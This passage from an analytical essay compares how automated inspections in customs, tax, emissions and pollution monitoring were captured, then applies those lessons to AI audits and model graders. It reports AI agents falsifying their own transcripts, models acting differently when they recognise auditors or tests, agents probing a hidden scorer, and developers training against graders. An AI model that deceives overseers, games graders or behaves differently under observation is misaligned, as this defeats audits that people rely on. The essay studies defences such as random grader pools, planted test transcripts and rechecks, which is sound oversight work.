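| The right to rerun | The auditor needs the same model, records and computing again | Partly, because a person needs access again but keeps what they remember |

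METR avoided the fourth dependence because it wrote its own instructions and adjusted them when the results were poor. It had the first three, since its model, computing and records all came from OpenAI, although it could ask for more records and criticise what it received.

An auditor can rely less on the audited company's model by using one from another developer. The company may object to sending its confidential records to a competitor, and the other model may refuse the work, as Fable 5 and Opus 5 did. The auditor could instead run a freely available model on computers it controls, if it can afford them and the model is good enough.

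Relying on logs is a problem for every auditor, but human auditors have other ways to learn what happened. An engineer may mention a failed test over lunch, or a team may seem oddly reluctant to discuss a project. An AI auditor that reads only transcripts would miss both. It could send employees questions, but they might be more careful in writing than in conversation.

Models under test may also treat auditors differently from ordinary users. Transluce found in August 2026 that models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. A human or AI auditor using an employee's account might therefore see unusually cautious behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised someone.

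Changes to a reporting threshold are easy to overlook because they leave every log and score intact. Suppose an AI auditor scores transcripts from 1 to 10 and reports those that reach 6. If the company raises the cut-off to 8, the number of reported problems will fall even though the models behave as before. A human auditor can also be lenient, but the company would have to persuade that person, who might object or resign. An AI agent would apply the new cut-off to every transcript, and outsiders would notice only if the company published the number or let someone else rerun the audit.

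## What the cases share and what follows for AI audits

The table shows which human step each automated check replaced and what happened next. The sizes are in different units, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Case | Human step removed | What that stopped | Where influence reappeared | Measured size | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs in Madagascar | Choosing an inspector | Brokers picking inspectors, wherever the draw ran honestly | IT staff who rigged the draw, then withheld files from an outside one | 3% of the port's tax revenue, then 2.6% | Researchers compared pairings with chance; an outside firm compared two lists |
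| Income tax in India | Choosing an officer and meeting the taxpayer | Open contact with a local officer | Alleged sale of case details and officers' names | Unknown | A taxpayer's representative refused an offer and complained |
| Tax audits in Senegal | Choosing half the firms to audit | Inspectors' control of that half of the list | Inspectors skipped more of those files, for unclear reasons | 17 points fewer audits carried out | Randomised experiment |
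| Property tax in Senegal | Estimating values | Officials' errors and sympathy | Nowhere that researchers found | Average error down 56% | Randomised experiment |
| Garage emissions tests | Sampling the exhaust | Misplaced probes and false numbers | Clean cars or simulators in place of the customer's car | A cheating device in over 0.5% of California's tests | Test data and undercover work |
| Volkswagen | None, since instruments already took the reading | A tester's influence on the number | Software that recognised the test | About 585,000 American cars | University road tests |
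| Air monitors in China | Reporting readings, then running stations | Editing the numbers | Wet air, blocked samplers and contracts for operators | Contracts lowered reported PM10 by about 4% | Press reports and satellite comparisons |
| Content moderation | Judging most posts | Most reviewers' discretion over ordinary posts | Protected accounts and false database claims | $23.4 million in one music fraud | Leaked documents, appeals and a prosecution |
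| Model graders | Rating answers | Pressure on individual raters | Training towards the grader, and graders' own preferences | Two early graders favoured themselves by 10 and 25 points | Comparison with human votes |
| AI-assisted audits | Reading most of the records | Delay more than capture | Company control of the model, computing and logs | Unknown | Auditors' own disclosures |

### Removed, moved or changed in kind

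Influence reappeared in every case in the table except Dakar's property values, which suggests that automation does not simply remove capture. In Dakar, ignorance explained the errors better than bribery did, so there was probably little capture to remove. China is the best evidence that automation can simply remove capture, since most of the accuracy gained seems to have lasted. Madagascar is the clearest evidence against this, because the port lost almost as much revenue in the year after the outside draw began as it had before. Chalendard and colleagues conclude that the reform set off a new form of manipulation that "rejuvenated systemic corruption".

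The Madagascar case therefore fits the view that automation only moves capture. The China case doesn't, because the operators' contracts undid only about an eighth of the gain in accuracy in the cities that signed them. The Volkswagen case doesn't fit well either, because nobody had captured the American testers. In Senegal's tax audits, discretion clearly moved, but nobody has shown that capture moved with it.

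Perhaps automation instead changes the kind of capture, giving fewer people more power and replacing bribery with engineering. The customs IT department, the smog-test simulator and Volkswagen's software fit this description. Other cases seem more old-fashioned: Chinese cities sprayed water into the air and signed service contracts, Indian middlemen allegedly telephoned taxpayers, and Senegalese inspectors left files unopened.

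Automated systems also tend to leave more records. The World Bank notes that any customs agency could repeat the Madagascar test with its own administrative data, and California has revoked more than a thousand licences based on test data alone. But a monitor's log doesn't show that someone used a water cannon. In the Indian tax case, according to the news site Indian Masterminds, investigators uncovered the alleged network by analysing a suspect's phone, not the tax department's system. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified passages in their own transcripts. Records help most when someone who doesn't control them can compare them with other evidence.

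None of these views covers every row, but in most rows influence reappeared at a step the inspected party or the operator still controlled. Customs staff controlled the flow of files to the draw, mechanics controlled what they plugged in, Volkswagen controlled the car's software, and cities controlled the air around the sensors. Dakar's property owners controlled no comparable step, because they couldn't easily change a building's size or location.

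### What never gets reported

The table can't show how often automated checks fail, because prosecutors and journalists have little reason to write about checks that work, and capture that nobody detects goes unrecorded.

Suppose 100 agencies automate a check and capture affects 40 of the new systems. Investigators expose half of those, and researchers publish studies of three of the 60 that work. The public then knows of 20 failures and three successes. It would know of the same number of each if capture affected 80 systems, investigators exposed a quarter of them, and researchers studied three of the 20 that worked. The true failure rate could be 40 or 80 percent, and it is not obvious which way the published cases mislead.

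Access to data adds another bias. Madagascar's customs management opened its records to researchers, but an agency with more to hide might refuse. The Senegalese experiments are the least exposed to this problem, because the researchers designed them before anyone knew the results.

### When the auditors stayed human

Automating a check makes the most sense if the human inspector caused the problem. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a different explanation, that auditors were unreliable because of who hired them.

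Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To guard against capture, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the board decertify firms that filed false reports.

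The safeguards had not worked. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

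The researchers and the board put a randomly chosen half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. The research team randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

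The researchers also had the colleges recheck factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of any pollutant falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

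Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7 percent of factories as above the particle limit, while the rechecks found 59 percent above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Average emissions from factories under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 percent drop. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

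Better auditors joining the scheme can't easily explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at factories that hadn't hired them. Higher profits are also an unlikely explanation. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring pollution properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs.

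Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. A factory can still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody rechecks the readings, and rechecks do little if lenient auditors still win more customers. Auditors still scheduled visits in advance, so a factory could run more cleanly on the day.

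The results suggest that, in Gujarat, the main cause of false reports was the factories' power to choose and pay the auditor. That power can't explain every case of capture. In Madagascar, brokers captured some customs inspectors even though the inspectors were salaried officials whom a computer was supposed to assign at random.

In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software that gives neither auditors nor regulators a choice. There appears to be no later test of whether auditors still report as truthfully. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report, India's national auditor (CAG) examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that some emissions figures didn't match the board's inspections or the factories' continuous monitors. This gives reason for doubt, though pollution varies from day to day, so a mismatch doesn't prove falsification.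 The audit reports also weren't public, which made it harder for outsiders to notice errors.

### Monitors with and without consequences

Gujarat tried automating the measurement as well. In Surat, the board required several hundred factories to install monitors in their chimneys that send readings continuously. Such a monitor doesn't weigh the particles. It records an electrical signal, x, and software converts this into an estimate of pollution, y:

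y = a + bx

Technicians find a and b by comparing the signal with samples taken by hand. *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan, 2023) identifies this calibration as a new opportunity to falsify data. If a is zero and the true value of b is 10, someone who records b as 6 makes every later reading 40 percent too low, without touching the monitor again.

*Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) reports that when factories arranged their own calibration, their monitors read consistently below what earlier manual inspections suggested. When the board ordered independent calibrations, true emissions turned out to be much higher. The project then added spot checks, encryption and statistical tests for suspicious data, and hid from the laboratories which factory each sample came from. After the final calibration, the monitors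 agreed closely with manual samples.

Even accurate monitors had no clear effect on pollution. The researchers randomly chose some factories to connect early and compared them with others that were due to connect later. At the end, the average particle concentration was about 20 milligrams per cubic metre lower in the connected group, with a margin of error of 56. The overall average was 185, so the experiment could have missed a reduction of as much as 40 percent. But repeated checks of how dark the factories' smoke was also showed no effect.

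A likely explanation is that the law let the board use the monitors to send warnings and decide where to inspect, but allowed it to penalise a factory only on the basis of a sample taken in person. Sudarshan shows data from one factory whose emissions dropped during a manual test and rose again afterwards, much as Volkswagen's did, though the factory needed no special software.

In 2019 the board gave the monitor readings financial consequences for some factories. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 318 factories that had to install monitors. The board randomly assigned 162 of them to a market in which a factory needed a permit for every kilogram of particles it emitted. Factories could buy and sell permits, and those without enough paid 200 rupees from a deposit for each kilogram not covered. If a monitor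 stopped sending data, the board filled the gap with an assumed emissions figure, which it set higher as more data went missing.

Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than those outside it and held enough permits 99 percent of the time. Part of the reduction came from the limit, which turned out to be stricter than the old rules and was later tightened by the board. The estimate also relies on the monitors, which factories in the market had more to gain by tampering with. It is therefore only as reliable as the safeguards on calibration. Still, the contrast with the earlier trial suggests that better measurement achieves little unless someone has to act on it.

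### Who supplies the grader, and who can practise on it

Replacing human auditors of AI systems with model graders would not, by itself, change who chooses and pays the auditor, which was the problem in Gujarat. A developer that picks its own grader could try several and keep the most lenient.

A regulator could copy Gujarat's solution by collecting a fixed fee from developers and using it to pay for randomly assigned graders. The fee would have to cover enough computing for a thorough reading, or graders would sample only a few pages of each transcript. Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they are the companies under audit. Grading with a rival's model would remove the developer's control but create a conflict of interest, since the rival might gain from a harsh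 verdict. A freely available model would avoid that conflict but would be less capable.

Even auditors who refuse fees can lose access, so randomly assigned auditors would also need a legal right to examine the models and records, including after they write a critical report.

A grader loses much of its value once developers can train against it. The regulator can publish the standard it applies but keep its graders and their instructions secret until it retires them. Drawing graders at random from a pool also helps. Suppose a developer has learned to fool three of the five graders in a pool, while the other two catch every bad transcript. If one randomly drawn grader reads each transcript, 60 percent of the bad ones pass. If three different graders read each transcript and any one of them can flag it, a bad one passes only when the draw picks the three that the developer can fool, or one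 time in ten. Using three graders also produces more false alarms. If each grader wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent transcripts, and their mistakes are unrelated, the three together flag about 14 percent.

Secrecy can't be a grader's only protection, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about a scorer they couldn't see. The official grader therefore also has to run on systems that the models under test can't reach.

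The pool also has to be varied, because graders with the same blind spots will all pass the same bad transcript. Duflo and colleagues mention a test in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. This is impractical in a factory, so they used rechecks. An AI regulator could measure how much graders' blind spots overlap by planting transcripts that contain known misbehaviour and counting how many get past every grader. The planted transcripts would have to look natural, since a model grader might recognise a test, as other models do.

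### Who holds the logs

Regulators could adapt Surat's rule for missing data to developers that hold their own logs. If a developer can't produce the log of a test, the regulator could count the test as failed, and apply harsher assumptions as the gaps add up. Some gaps will be due to technical faults, but Surat's market treated all missing data the same way, whatever the cause, and factories in the market reported more reliably than those outside it.

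That rule works only if someone knows a log is missing. The outside firm in Madagascar compared two lists, and an AI regulator could likewise compare the test runs a developer discloses with the billing records for the computers that ran them. It would also help if the computers sent a copy of each log to an outside party as they wrote it, before anyone could edit it.

The results can also show signs of gaming. Gujarat's false readings clustered just under the legal limit. Similarly, if a developer must report every transcript that a grader scores at 6 or higher, an unusual number of fives would be a reason to look more closely.

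### How many verdicts people should recheck

Many governments already require a person to oversee automated decisions. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, the requirement can make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame to the person operating it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for an American federal agency, Karanicolas (2024) also warns that human review isn't always meaningful.

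Green's criticism concerns people who oversee an algorithm as it makes each decision. In a random recheck, the reviewer instead judges a few cases afresh, without seeing the grader's verdict, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Green's findings don't directly cover such rechecks, but Green's demand for evidence that human oversight works before an agency relies on it still applies.

If a share q of all verdicts is corrupted and people recheck n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

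P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

provided a reviewer always recognises a corrupted verdict. For a 95 percent chance, n has to be about 3 divided by q. If reviewers recognise only half of the corrupted verdicts, the number doubles.

| Share of verdicts corrupted | Rechecks needed if reviewers recognise all of them | Rechecks needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 600 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |

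These numbers hardly depend on how many verdicts there are, so 300 rechecks are about as informative for 10 million verdicts as for 100,000. As with the refrigerator software, this advantage depends on one corrupted system leaving traces across all its work, whereas Gujarat's auditors could each cheat separately.

The advantage disappears if the corruption is narrow, as it was in Madagascar, where brokers saved their arrangements for the most valuable cargo. Suppose a grader issues 10,000 verdicts but only ten of them determine whether a developer may release a model. If the developer corrupts one of those ten, 300 random rechecks would have a 97 percent chance of missing it. People should therefore recheck every decisive verdict and sample the rest.

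Honest disagreement also makes corruption harder to detect by rechecking verdicts. If reviewers disagree with 5 percent of sound verdicts, 300 rechecks will produce about 15 innocent disagreements alongside three corrupted verdicts, and someone has to tell them apart. Where experts barely agree, as with research proposals, a recheck can't reliably identify corruption.

Long transcripts are harder still to recheck. At two hours each, 300 rechecks take 600 hours, which a small team can manage in a month or so. But a transcript of five million tokens would take 250 hours to read, and rechecking 300 of them would take one person more than 37 years of full-time work. Reviewers would have to check short excerpts or trace individual findings back to the raw record. These checks can expose false statements in the grader's report but are much less likely to reveal what the grader left out.

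### Whether to keep people in the check at all

The best argument for removing people entirely comes from Dakar, where the property algorithm was more accurate without the officials' entries. Any step left to a person is open to pressure, and human auditors of AI miss a great deal even with AI help. An overseer could also measure a model grader's favouritism directly by giving it the same transcript a thousand times and changing only the developer's name, a test no human auditor would sit through. If the people who remain only approve verdicts they can't evaluate, they may add opportunities for capture and very little protection.

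But Dakar still relied on human judgement. The algorithm was trained on the licensed assessors' valuations, and without them nobody would have known that it was more accurate than the officials. AI models change far faster than buildings, so a grader that was accurate in spring may be wrong about the models of the following autumn. New human judgements are the main way to find out, because planted cases reveal only the failures someone thought to plant, and incidents in real use come too late.

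This favours having models do most of the reading and keeping a small number of well-paid people to recheck their work, answerable to neither the developer nor the grader's operator. The regulator also needs to act on what these people find. Karanicolas recommends that agencies plan for failing systems and be willing to retire them. Retiring a system would be hard for a regulator that had dismissed its human auditors.
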